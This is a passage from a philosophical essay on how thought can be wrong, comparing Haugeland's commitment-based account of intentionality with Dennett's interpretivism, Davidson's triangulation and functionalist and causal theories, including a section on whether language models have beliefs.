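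She contrasts it with what she calls cognitive error. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he can see where they go wrong. He should have done better, which nobody would say of the bird. Joe's error is both a misrepresentation and a breach, because he has violated a norm of reasoning that applies to him.

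The bird is somewhat less like the person who falls on the steps than the comparison suggests. She can go back and count them, and she knows that a staircase doesn't change length between looks. The bird's hunger shows that things went badly for it, but not that it was wrong *about the butterfly*. If its state meant only "yellow", the bird was right and went hungry through bad luck. Toribio needs the history of the species to establish that the state meant "poisonous". But she has found a real gap, because if history can establish this, a bird meets the condition in the first step without being responsible for anything, and Haugeland has to bring responsibility in later.

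The second step may seem to confuse being wrong with finding out. The man in the valley was wrong when he said "deer", and would still have been wrong if he had gone straight home, so it seems he needed the standard only to discover his mistake. Haugeland can reply that without the standard there would have been no mistake to discover, because "deer" might as well have meant "deer, or cow a long way off". The man rules this reading out by holding that an animal doesn't change kind as he walks towards it, so his word has to apply to the same animals near and far.

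This is a good reply if nothing else can rule out the disjunctive reading. If the man's evolutionary history or the causal role of his state could rule it out, he would need standards only to find his errors. The second step is therefore no stronger than Haugeland's case against the rival theories.

Haugeland also requires standards that exclude *most* conceivable findings, although excluding some would be enough for a person to be able to be wrong. He needs "most" because he is thinking about knowledge. Suppose the chemist's theory permitted nine out of every ten results she could get. A result would then fit the theory mostly by luck, and a belief she held on such grounds would hardly be true "nonaccidentally".

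### Who upholds the standard

Toribio uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to explain how a rule can govern anything. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists end up the same. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he has to correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has to change what is in the basket. Haugeland would call the detective's list a factual rule, because it records what happens, and the shopper's a governing rule, because it lays down what is to happen.

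A factual rule excludes nothing, so if the chemist's theory were only a record of what metals had done so far, she could add "tin got heavier" and carry on. In "Two Dogmas of Rationalism", first published in *Giving a Damn*, Haugeland writes that to take a proposition as a law is to "insist or require that empirical results be compatible with it". So when a result doesn't match her law, the chemist at first assumes that something is wrong with the result, as the shopper does when his basket doesn't match his list. But she can't correct the tin as he corrects his basket, and if she can't find a fault in the weighing either, she may have to change the law, as the detective changes his list.

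The third step seems right about laws. Somebody has to treat them as laws, and a chemist who dismisses the extra weight commits a breach. It is less clear that this somebody has to be the thinker. When the neighbour decided whether the sunbathing woman believed it was raining, he was the one who insisted that her beliefs be rational. Haugeland uses the same word for the chemist, who insists that metals obey a law. But a person could be the object of the neighbour's kind of insistence without insisting on anything herself.

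They can be connected. The chemist can't insist that metals obey her law unless she refuses to accept a set of findings that conflict under it. She has to notice that "the tin gave something off", "nothing got in" and "the powder is heavier" don't fit together, and do something about it. So if she is to hold the tin to a standard at all, she has to demand of herself the same consistency that the neighbour demands of the woman from outside.

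Suppose a technician weighs the tin he is given and writes down the numbers without caring what they are, and a supervisor compares them and follows up the conflicts. We might say that the technician's figures are about the tin only because of the supervisor, much as marks on a map are about a coast because of the map-maker. On Haugeland's definition, that would make their intentionality derivative. Not every set of figures can depend on a supervisor, so somebody must uphold standards on their own account. But this argument doesn't show that *every* thinker must. It is consistent with a laboratory in which one person cares and ten do not, and the ten presumably still have thoughts about tin.

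Haugeland combines two demands in the fourth step. Violations must be able to turn up, meaning that people could recognise cases in the excluded zone, and the whole effort must be able to break down. The second demand is needed because a chemist who noticed every violation but kept her theory regardless would be in the astrologer's position. If she is ready to say that phlogiston is light when metals gain weight, heavy when they lose it, and weightless when nothing changes, no reading of the balance can change what she believes about metals. Her insistence is about the tin only if she would give it up when the tin's behaviour kept contradicting her theory. I know of no better defence of the demand for breakdown, and it does not depend on anything in Heidegger.

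The defence supports a claim about the chemist's attitude. It doesn't follow that her theory must be one that could really collapse. Suppose the modern account of burning, on which metals gain weight by combining with oxygen, is true and will never give trouble. Chemists who hold it still have beliefs about metals, provided they would drop it if their results kept going against it. Haugeland concludes that a thinker "could fail", but his argument shows only that a thinker must be prepared for breakdown.

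The argument also doesn't show that the thinker must have a stake, in the sense of something of her own to lose. If her theory failed, a chemist with a private income might lose only the theory. The priest loses his whole idea of who he is, but that thought comes from Heidegger, not from the first four steps.

### From science to the rest of thought

Most thinking isn't science, but Haugeland says in the 2002 chapter that he could make basically the same case for common sense, "perhaps with more work and less clarity". The reviewer in *Computationalism* is not at all convinced, and points out that people developed the elaborate methods of science precisely because they don't usually learn things that way. There is also innate and bodily knowledge, which nobody acquired by criticising anything. The reviewer's extreme case is the immune system, which contains what the immunologist Cohen calls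 internal images of its environment. These images arise through amplification and selection. They match the environment far too well for the match to be an accident, yet no one has taken responsibility for them.

Haugeland could answer that matching isn't the same as being true. A key matches its lock, and not by accident, but it can't be true or false of the lock. When an immune system attacks the body's own tissue, it is hard to say whether it has made a mistake about the tissue or has simply damaged it. The bird example raises the same difficulty, so the immune system example doesn't refute Haugeland unless some biological theory of error succeeds.

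The reviewer's complaint about ordinary knowledge is more serious. Suppose a woman is sure that she left her keys on the kitchen table, but finds them in her coat. She decides that she misremembered, or asks who has been in the kitchen, rather than concluding that keys move by themselves. In a passage from *Having Thought* quoted in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Haugeland says that we would repudiate as unreal any supposed things that popped in and out of existence or changed their properties capriciously. The woman holds her keys to that standard, and she gives a damn about the conflict, if only because she is late for work. So the responsibility involved in scientific work extends to ordinary knowledge too.

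The deeper kind carries over less well. Nobody has ever had to give up the belief that there are physical objects, and the woman has probably never considered giving it up. She might consider it if her keys, and then her furniture, began to appear and disappear at random, but she would be as likely to think she was ill. Arithmetic is an even harder case. If she puts seven apples and five apples in a bowl and counts eleven, she will assume that she miscounted or that one rolled away, and it is hard to describe any series of counts that would make her give up the belief that seven and five make twelve. Haugeland's argument suits a science that has rivals and a history of revolutions. He would need a separate argument to show that every kind of thought carries the same risk.

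### Animals and infants

In the 2002 chapter, Haugeland says that animals, like robots, have only ersatz intentionality. They seem to have beliefs when we explain their behaviour by attributing beliefs to them, but on his view they have no genuine intentionality. He is more guarded in the interview, where he says that the deeper responsibility, "at least sometimes and in some people", is a prerequisite for the kind of original intentionality that is, so far as we know, distinctive of humanity. This leaves room for another kind that animals might have.

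The guarded version is easier to defend. A dog that sees a ball roll behind a sofa may run to the far end to meet it, and search if it doesn't come out. Haugeland himself says that practical skills are tested by success or failure in the world, and the dog's skills are tested this way all day. But when the dog can't find the ball, it eventually gives up, and doesn't seem to ask whether it misjudged the ball or whether balls behave differently from how it had supposed.

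Rouse describes the difference in terms of love, which Haugeland called "the mark of the human". An animal may want things because they are good for it, which Rouse calls "narcissistic intentionality". People have this too, but they can also be open to what a thing might be apart from their needs and let it change them, as someone who loves another person lets that person change what seems possible. For Rouse, this openness connects love with death in Haugeland's sense, because people who lose one way of understanding things can encounter them in a new way.

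This may well accurately describe something that people do and dogs don't, but it gives no reason to call the dog's intentionality ersatz. If the dog can be wrong about where the ball is, it meets the condition in the first step. To deny that it does, Haugeland has to rely on his solution to the disjunction problem.

Infants make the difficulty worse because they grow into the people Haugeland has in mind. A one-year-old who points at a cow and says "doggie" has no theory to put at risk. If each thinker has to be committed, then either she is not yet thinking about the cow, or commitment begins much earlier than Haugeland's examples suggest. The phrase "in some people" allows a third possibility. Her parents correct her and hold her words to a standard that she will later uphold for herself, so perhaps it is enough that she is growing up among committed people.

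The child's thought can depend on her parents in this way without its intentionality being derivative. A map's intentionality is derivative because the map means what its makers use it to mean. But the parents didn't make the child think that the cow was a dog, and her thought can depend on other people without being about whatever they say it is about. If Haugeland accepts this reply, his conclusion changes. Original intentionality would then require that *some* thinkers be prepared for breakdown, and a particular thinker might have it by living among them.

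### Answering to other people

Bennett Helm, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks that Haugeland leaves out this dependence on others. As Pedersen reports his chapter, Helm imagines somebody who makes up new rules for chess and so redefines what the pieces are. Say she slides her bishop sideways. Her opponent objects, and she replies that she has committed herself to a standard that lets bishops do this. If the standards make the piece what it is, and they hold because she is committed to them, it isn't obvious what he can say. A scientist could dismiss an awkward result in the same way. Helm replies that people have to answer to one another, so nobody can shrug off a colleague's objection by claiming to live in another "science world". On his account, objective truth requires a commitment to belonging to a community whose members hold one another responsible for what they believe.

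Haugeland has a good reply to the chess player. Someone who changes her standards whenever they are inconvenient isn't committed to any standards, including the new ones. She is revising at the first sign of trouble, which he says makes a farce of testing, and her opponent can point this out without appealing to what other chess players think. Haugeland also distinguishes commitment to chess from an agreement to play by the rules "on pain of being rejected". A player who breaks her commitment risks no longer having a game to play, whether or not anyone expels her from the club.

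Haugeland says we would repudiate as unreal, among other things, supposed things that differ in character depending on who looks at them, or that are "accessible only to specific individuals". This is a standard for objects, but upholding it involves other people. A scientist who upholds it has to take an interest when a colleague weighs the same powder and gets a different result. She can't dismiss the colleague's figure as belonging to another world, because by her own standard there is one powder and it has one weight.

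The reply is weaker against a person who is stubborn and sincere. Suppose a chemist has worked alone for thirty years with his own standards. He doesn't change them to avoid criticism, since nobody criticises him. But he may have relaxed them too gradually to notice, and he has only his own impression that he is as strict as ever. Haugeland can say that the chemist is still answerable to the metals, and that his measurements of them will contradict his theory if it is bad enough. But the metals only give him weights to measure, and it would take another chemist to ask why he stopped using the better balance.

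Haugeland could accept this with little change to his view. He already has to appeal to other people to count technicians and small children as thinkers, and he can agree that people seldom stay honest about their standards without others around them. He would still deny that colleagues' agreement makes anyone right. When the chemist's colleagues ask about his balance, they want to know what the metal weighs, and they could all be wrong about that.

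## Interpretivism: beliefs as patterns that an interpreter can use

Dennett requires much less of a thinker than Haugeland does. On Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs if an observer could reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent, even if nobody ever tries. The thing doesn't have to care whether its beliefs are true or fit together.

### The intentional strategy

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner is relying on physics, and so takes the *physical stance*. Someone who sets an alarm clock takes the *design stance*: she assumes that it will work as its makers intended, and doesn't need to know whether it contains a spring or a battery. (If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, she will have to go back to physics.) The *intentional stance*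 has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose a woman is playing against a chess program. Its rook could take her knight, but one of her pawns protects the knight. The program has received every move so far, so it ought to have true beliefs about where the pieces are. Its makers built it to win, so it ought to want to win, and therefore not to give up a rook for a knight, which is worth less. She predicts that it will leave the knight alone, without needing to know anything about its code or chips. She can seldom predict the exact move, but Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that such reasoning usually eliminates ninety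 per cent of the legal moves.

Dennett's rule for working out what a thing ought to believe is to attribute to it all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched somebody load a gun, for example, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule yields only true beliefs, so a false belief needs a special explanation, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. A drinker who thinks there is a snake on the next barstool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. So on this view, a thing can misrepresent the world only if it gets most things right.

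### What makes a pattern real

A sceptic could call all this a useful fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett replies with six pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program filled each row with alternating runs of ten dots, starting with ten black, to make five black bars. Random noise then changed some of the dots. The bars are still visible in frames A and C, which have 25 per cent noise, and are almost perfect in frame D. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

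Listing all 900 dots of a frame transmits it exactly and takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. A shorter description of frame D gives the bars and then lists the exceptions (dot 57, dot 88 and so on). On his account, data contain a real pattern if *some* description of them is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He relies on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it.

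The amount of noise matters, and so does the method of listing exceptions. It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so listing the wrong dots by number saves nothing once ninety of them are wrong. A cleverer code can exploit the fact that most dots are right. These are the approximate costs in bits, leaving out the short description of the bars themselves:

| Share of dots that are wrong | Number of wrong dots | Cost of listing each by number | Cost with the best possible code |
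| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

With a quarter of the dots wrong, the best code still saves about 170 bits, and someone who used the bars to bet on each dot would win three times out of four. The code saves nothing if half the dots are wrong, and the bars are then no help in betting. If beliefs are patterns of this sort, a person could often act irrationally, given her beliefs and desires, and still have them.

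Recognising a pattern in behaviour can greatly reduce the work needed to predict it. Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders move, can contain a working computer built out of gliders and similar shapes, which could play chess. One estimate that Dennett quotes puts such a machine at about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer could predict the next configuration by applying Conway's rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps. She could instead recognise that the machine is playing chess and work out White's best move.

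Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were sentences written in the brain. For him, the rough pattern that people see in one another's behaviour is real only if a cleaner pattern inside the head produces it, as the perfect bars in Dennett's program produced the noisy ones. Dennett answered with a second set of frames, in which he scattered dots thickly around five centres and thinly between them, with no edges. He then repeatedly placed a small window on the frame at random and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no perfect set of bars had ever existed. He thinks that the rational order in people's behaviour could come about like this, from many small processes that evolution and learning have shaped. On this view, a creature's brain need not contain the rules of good reasoning, just as a bird's wing need not contain the principles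 of aerodynamics.

This bears on the third step of Haugeland's argument, that standards exclude something only if somebody upholds them. Nobody upholds aerodynamics, yet it rules out most possible wing shapes, because birds with those shapes could not fly. Haugeland can reply that such shapes are merely absent, whereas a contradictory belief is *wrong*. The interpretivist then has to explain what makes the belief wrong, and Dennett explains it by what an interpreter has to assume.

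### Wrong predictions and hopeless cases

Suppose that the chess program takes the knight after all. It may have seen a combination that the woman missed, or a bug may make it misplace her pawn, so that it acted sensibly on a false belief. She can also put the move down to noise and keep her interpretation, accepting that it will sometimes predict the wrong move. But if the program goes on making moves that serve no purpose she can think of, the strategy fails, and "it believes" no longer describes anything. The interpreter has to notice and explain the odd moves, but the program doesn't, whereas Haugeland's chemist has to find out for herself why the tin got heavier.

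An interpreter can't work out what a program believes without assuming that it is rational. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, defends this assumption against Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who thought that psychologists might establish people's beliefs one at a time. The psychologists might then discover that people who believe one thing, and believe that a second follows from it, believe the second 87 per cent of the time. Dennett imagines testing this with a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire. Somebody marks "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the lawn is wet" true, but "the lawn is wet" false. The researcher would ask whether he had understood the questions, and if he went on answering like this, that would be the best possible evidence that he hadn't. So the researcher can't first settle what he believes and then count his lapses. Finding sentences written in his brain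 wouldn't help either, because she would have to assume that he was rational in order to translate them.

This is a good argument that a believer's breaches must be exceptions. When a man's answers conflict, Dennett recommends looking for another belief that fits the man's actions more closely. That is the interpreter's job, as it was the job of the sunbathing woman's neighbour.

The interpreter's choices can affect what counts as an error. Dennett describes two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but take it for two different computing machines. Both think it occasionally makes mistakes, but they disagree about which outputs are mistakes. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

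Dennett thinks the same could happen with a person. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a way of interpreting a woman called Ella, and both predict her behavior well. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. They might disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that even when they disagree about suicide, the outcome need not show that only one of them was describing her real beliefs.

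Haugeland would say that if nothing determines which of the device's outputs are errors, the device makes none. Dennett can agree about the device but deny that the point applies much beyond it. In *True Believers*, he calls radically different interpretations of equal merit "practically negligible" for anything as complex as a human being, because an interpretation has to fit so much behaviour. But if Brown and Jones are possible at all, then whether Ella made a particular mistake may sometimes depend on who is interpreting her. For Haugeland, that would mean giving up the idea that her beliefs answer to their objects.

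### Dennett's reply to "Pattern and Being"

Haugeland complained that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses, sometimes for whatever an observer can recognise and sometimes for an arrangement that exists regardless of who is looking. Dennett replies that the definition of randomness unites them, because if a series isn't random, some possible observer could recognise its pattern, even if that observer had to be as large as the universe. He concedes a smaller point, that he should have asked when a pattern's features are real (the bars in the frames) rather than its *elements* (the dots).

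The real disagreement between Haugeland and Dennett is about recognition. Haugeland means an achievement that can go wrong. Dennett says he meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently, and should perhaps have used a more modest term, such as "pattern-transduction". He adds that such recognition need not start from the parts. For example, a reader may identify a distant word as "boat" from the words around it, and only then see that the first letter is a b. Someone could even learn to recognise the word without knowing any letters.

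All of that may be true, but it doesn't solve the problem raised by the coin detector. A reaction alone doesn't determine what would count as a mistake, so Dennett needs something else to determine what a state is about.

Engel (1995) makes a related objection in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, but he never works out how the pattern of belief relates to anything physical, whereas physicists can specify which forces a centre of gravity is abstracted from. Engel also asks what makes such an abstraction a good one. If it is only success in prediction, Dennett has not moved far towards realism, and if it is a match with some independent reality, he should say what that reality is.

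Dennett gave a partial answer in *Real Patterns*. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, because more of the people who see it in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters would affect the crowd much less than changing what they mean to passers-by. Dennett concludes that the beliefs have causal power in the ordinary scientific sense, since varying them varies the result. This makes them more than a bookkeeping device, but it leaves open Engel's question about their physical basis. Dennett declines to take up questions of this kind. In the 1993 essay he says he will feel obliged to state his ontology once professional ontologists agree about easier cases, such as smiles and centres of gravity.

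### Thermostats, Martians and a machine with a very long list

If being predictable is enough for having beliefs, many things seem to have them. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. If it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as a believer gives people no predictive power they didn't already have. They knew it would do nothing, and made up beliefs and desires to match.

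He allows even the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he admits that these are hardly about rooms or boilers. Someone could connect the same device to a water tank or a train's speed control, and the state that had meant "too cold" would then mean "too empty" or "too slow". The coin detector that was moved to Panama is the same kind of case.

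Dennett then improves the thermostat by giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the device would work, until nobody can think of one. If someone moved it to a water tank, it would register the change and go into a different state. At that point, Dennett says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. In place of Haugeland's standards, he relies on the number and variety of a state's connections to make it about heat, so the device need not insist on anything.

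However, the improved thermostat is more like Haugeland's man in the valley than Dennett suggests. It has several ways of finding out the same thing, and these can disagree. If its thermometer reads 25 degrees while everybody in the room is shivering, a well-designed device would have to discount one of the two, which it can do only if it treats both as evidence about a single temperature. A machine rich enough to satisfy Dennett will therefore probably check some of its findings against each other. But it need not be prepared to give up the assumption that the room has one temperature.

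Many people will feel that the simple thermostat should not count as having beliefs. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" to exclude it, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A dog may reach a ball behind the sofa by going round, squeezing underneath, or whining until somebody moves the sofa. These movements have little in common except that the dog wants the ball. But whenever the thermostat turns on the boiler, the same strip of metal has bent in the same way, so the bending strip already unites these episodes without any talk of beliefs. Bennett accepts that this makes the matter one of degree.

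Another worry is that belief becomes relative to the observer's ignorance. Engineers don't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, and Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently clever Martians might not need to attribute any to people, since they could predict every movement from physics. Dennett imagines a prediction contest between such a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that somebody is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human, who overhears her, predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict the same thing only by calculating a huge number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Dennett thinks that a Martian who did this would still miss something objective, because he wouldn't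 see that another route or another shop would have led to the same result.

In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", Ned Block imagines a harder case, a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have written out every conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine is about as intelligent as a toaster, even though an interpreter who treats it as an intelligent speaker will predict it very well.

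One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge had a choice of 1,000 remarks at each of twenty turns, the list would need about 10^60 entries, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues that his apparently shallow test puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that passes it, and he is right in practice, since any machine we could actually build would need a rich internal organisation to do what Block's does. But Block was discussing what intelligence *is*. If the impossible machine would have no thoughts, then having thoughts must involve something besides being predictable as a thinker.

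Dennett's thermostat suggests another response. Block's machine is connected to its surroundings only through the keyboard, so it would continue the conversation unchanged if the room filled with smoke. Yet Block could lengthen the list to cover camera images and movements. Bennett's condition doesn't clearly exclude the machine either. One mechanism produces all its replies, but nobody could use that mechanism to predict a reply without having the list.

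An interpretivist could also credit the intelligence in the replies to the programmers. This is surely the natural response, and it would make the meaning of the machine's remarks derivative, like that of a letter. But Dennett cannot easily give this response, because he thinks that natural selection designed people and that having a designer doesn't stop something from being a believer. He has to either call the machine a believer or add a requirement about how a believer produces its behaviour. Adding the requirement is more plausible, but then a system's beliefs no longer depend only on how well an observer can predict it.

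### Davidson on surprise and triangulation

Donald Davidson agrees with Dennett that nobody can attribute beliefs without assuming that the believer is largely rational. As Haugeland pointed out, though, Davidson is more of a realist about the beliefs attributed. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett traces the difference to how each of them understands rival interpretations. For Davidson, two equally good interpretations of a person are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Davidson doesn't allow for a case like that of Brown and Jones, who make different predictions and are equally entitled to them.

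Unlike Dennett, Davidson also argues, in "Rational Animals" (1982), that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief, and so understands that beliefs can be false. In his example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. He thinks that to be surprised, he has to be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and that this awareness is itself a belief about a belief. He holds that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way.

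A dog whose ball fails to come out from behind the sofa may be startled and search for it, but on Davidson's view it isn't surprised unless it thinks it was mistaken. Critics can object that a creature could change its mind without thinking about its own thoughts. It could go from "the ball is there" to "the ball isn't there" by thinking only about the ball. Davidson would answer that such a creature has merely replaced one state with another, and that we, not the creature, describe the first state as a false belief. That is true, but Dennett doesn't require the creature to describe its own states this way.

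Davidson uses what he calls *triangulation* to explain where the idea of error comes from. Someone who can't move can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. If she can move, she can take a second bearing, and the tree is where the two lines cross. With thought, Davidson says, the second bearing comes from another creature. When a child says "cow", she is responding to a cow, but also to the light reaching her eyes and to the activity in her retina, and all three are present every time. If her father also responds to the cow, and each responds to the other's response, what they have in common is the cow. They can also respond differently to it, which gives each a reason to think they may be wrong about the cow. Davidson thought this required language. He admitted he didn't know how to prove it, but said he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the notion of objective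 truth.

It isn't obvious why the second bearing has to come from somebody else. The man in the valley took both bearings himself, first by listening to the animal and then by walking up to it. Davidson could reply that these are bearings on one thing only if the man already takes them to be, and that a creature that had always been alone would just have had one experience after another. Haugeland would accept the first part, but he gives the man's standard the role that Davidson gives the second person.

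Davidson's position therefore lies between Dennett's and Haugeland's. Davidson thinks a believer must understand that it can be wrong, which Dennett doesn't require of his chess program. Haugeland also requires a thinker to be prepared to find that her standards don't work and to give them up. Davidson requires nothing like this, and he could hardly require it of the norms of rationality, since he thinks that anyone who gave those up would no longer have any beliefs.

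### Language models as intentional systems

To an interpretivist, whether a language model has beliefs is mostly a question about its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), divide the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find quite strong evidence for the representations but reach no firm conclusion about the dispositions.

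An experiment they discuss shows why the two questions differ. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves, and it couldn't have done this by memorising every possible position, as Block's machine would, because there are far too many. Another program then used only the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of just 1.7 per cent. So the model seems to keep track of the board. But a person playing against it would also want to know what it is trying to do. If it aims only at legal moves, she can't predict that it will avoid a terrible one, whereas she could predict this of the chess program.

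Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question about chatbots is whether what chatbots write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They think language models' behaviour in game environments suggests the kind of rich planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but that the data don't settle the matter. They contrast their approach with Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's more direct argument, in a 2025 work, that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

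Stability could be a problem. Suppose a user asks a model to play a greedy shopkeeper. For an hour it haggles, invents rival customers and refuses to lower its price, and anyone who attributes a desire for money to it will predict it well. In another conversation, a user asks the same model to play a generous shopkeeper, and it gives everything away, so the first interpretation fails completely. An interpreter might conclude that the model never wanted money and only wanted to do what the user asked. The philosopher Keith Frankish has suggested a similar interpretation, on which a language model plays a "chat game" and aims to make good moves in it.

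This covers both conversations but predicts less about either. To predict what the greedy shopkeeper will say to an offer of half price, the user still has to think about what a greedy man would want. On Dennett's account, both patterns may be real, because each lets someone predict more with less effort, and there may be no further fact about which set of desires is the model's own. An interpretivist who wanted a more definite answer could look for beliefs and goals that stay the same whatever part the model is playing.

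She would also have to allow for the fact that the model learned from text written by people with beliefs and desires. Its replies would show some of the patterns of belief and desire even if it had learned only which sentences tend to follow which. To test for this, she could put the model in situations unlike those in its training text and compare predictions based on the goals she attributes to it with predictions based only on what people usually write next. If the goal-based predictions were no more accurate, attributing goals to the model would add as little as attributing them to the lectern.

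## Functionalism and teleosemantics: failure as malfunction

Block's conversation machine is awkward for interpretivists because its replies are sensible but it only looks them up in a list. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so they hold that a system believes something only if a state inside it plays the role of a belief. They can deny that the machine has beliefs because its internal states only help it find the next line in a list.

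### What a belief does

A man sees drops on his window and comes to believe it is raining. He wants dry shirts and believes his shirts are on the line, so he runs into the garden. There he finds that the drops came from his neighbour's sprinkler, and he stops believing it is raining. A functionalist holds that the man's state is a belief about rain because it has causes and effects like these. A state with the same role could be made of something other than neurons, much as a brick or a dictionary can be a doorstop.

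In 1972 David Lewis proposed a method for defining mental states in this way. He would join the commonplaces about the mind into one long sentence and replace every mental word with a variable. A very small version would read: "There are states x and y such that rain in front of open eyes usually causes x, and x and y together usually cause a person to take cover." Whatever fits the description of x is the belief that it is raining, and whatever fits that of y is the desire to stay dry.

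Rationality comes in only as part of this description, which includes the fact that people's beliefs usually lead to sensible conclusions and actions. Lewis also allowed that a state could count if it fitted the description nearly enough. If the man believes that it is raining and that his shirts are outside, but goes on reading the paper, his belief is doing its job badly, like a doorstop that slips. He doesn't have to mind this for the state to fit the description. The woman who sunbathes while saying that it is pouring does not believe that it is raining, because no state of hers does enough of that belief's job. Her neighbour reached the same verdict by insisting that her beliefs be rational, but the functionalist can reach it without that requirement.

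Functionalists disagree about how closely to specify a mental state's role. Hilary Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of an abstract computing machine that models its mind. Others take the role from scientific psychology. A machine that reasons by quite different steps from a human being may then have no beliefs, a result critics call chauvinism.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on most of these theories some machines already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a group of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file in plain English that initially lists its job, relationships and goals. Whenever the character observes something, the program adds a sentence to the file. A language model then picks out the sentences that matter, draws general conclusions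 from them, and writes a plan for the day. One character, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in planning it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the character's beliefs and desires with sentences in its file, since these guide what it does roughly as beliefs and desires would. They say that the characters' language of thought is English, and treat it as obvious that an English sentence can be true or false. But the sentences in the file are about parties because English speakers use "party" for parties, so their meaning might be derivative, like that of a shopping list. A sentence's role in the program explains how it guides the character, but we still need to know what would make a state about something, and sometimes wrong about it, if nobody had given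 it a meaning.

### Every mistake becomes a success

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it, in the way that smoke means fire. This theory counts too many causes as what the state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that dogs cause thoughts of dogs, but a blow to the head might also cause such a thought, and the thought isn't about the blow.

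The man in the valley illustrates the disjunction problem. If the state that makes him say "deer" is about whatever causes it, then it is about distant cows as well as deer, and he is never wrong. Haugeland appealed to the man's own standard that animals don't change kind, but a causal theorist needs some other fact that makes deer the right cause and cows the wrong one.

We can't define D's meaning as whatever causes it in good conditions, such as daylight and close range, because which conditions are good depends on what D means. Daylight and close range are good only for someone who is trying to pick out deer. If D means "deer or distant cow", he makes no mistakes at dusk or at noon, so dusk is just as good.

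Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out an argument of Kripke's that applies to any account of this sort. Someone who means *horse* by "horse" would be correct to apply the word to horses in Imperial Armenia or on Alpha Centauri, and incorrect to apply it to cows anywhere. There are infinitely many such truths, but she has only a finite set of dispositions. More importantly, a disposition implies at most that she *will* use the word in a certain way, not that she *should*, since people can be disposed to make mistakes. Boghossian warns that whether the argument ultimately succeeds is a much more complicated question.

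Many philosophers have turned to biology for the missing "should". A stopped heart is still supposed to pump blood, and that would be true even if nobody had ever thought about hearts.

### Dretske on learning

Fred Dretske began with information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where he held that a signal carries the information that something is a deer only if, given the signal, the probability that it is a deer is 1. If one in ten occurrences of a signal D comes from a distant cow, the probability is only 0.9, so D carries only the information that there is a deer or a distant cow. False information is therefore impossible by definition, and Dretske needed another way to explain error.

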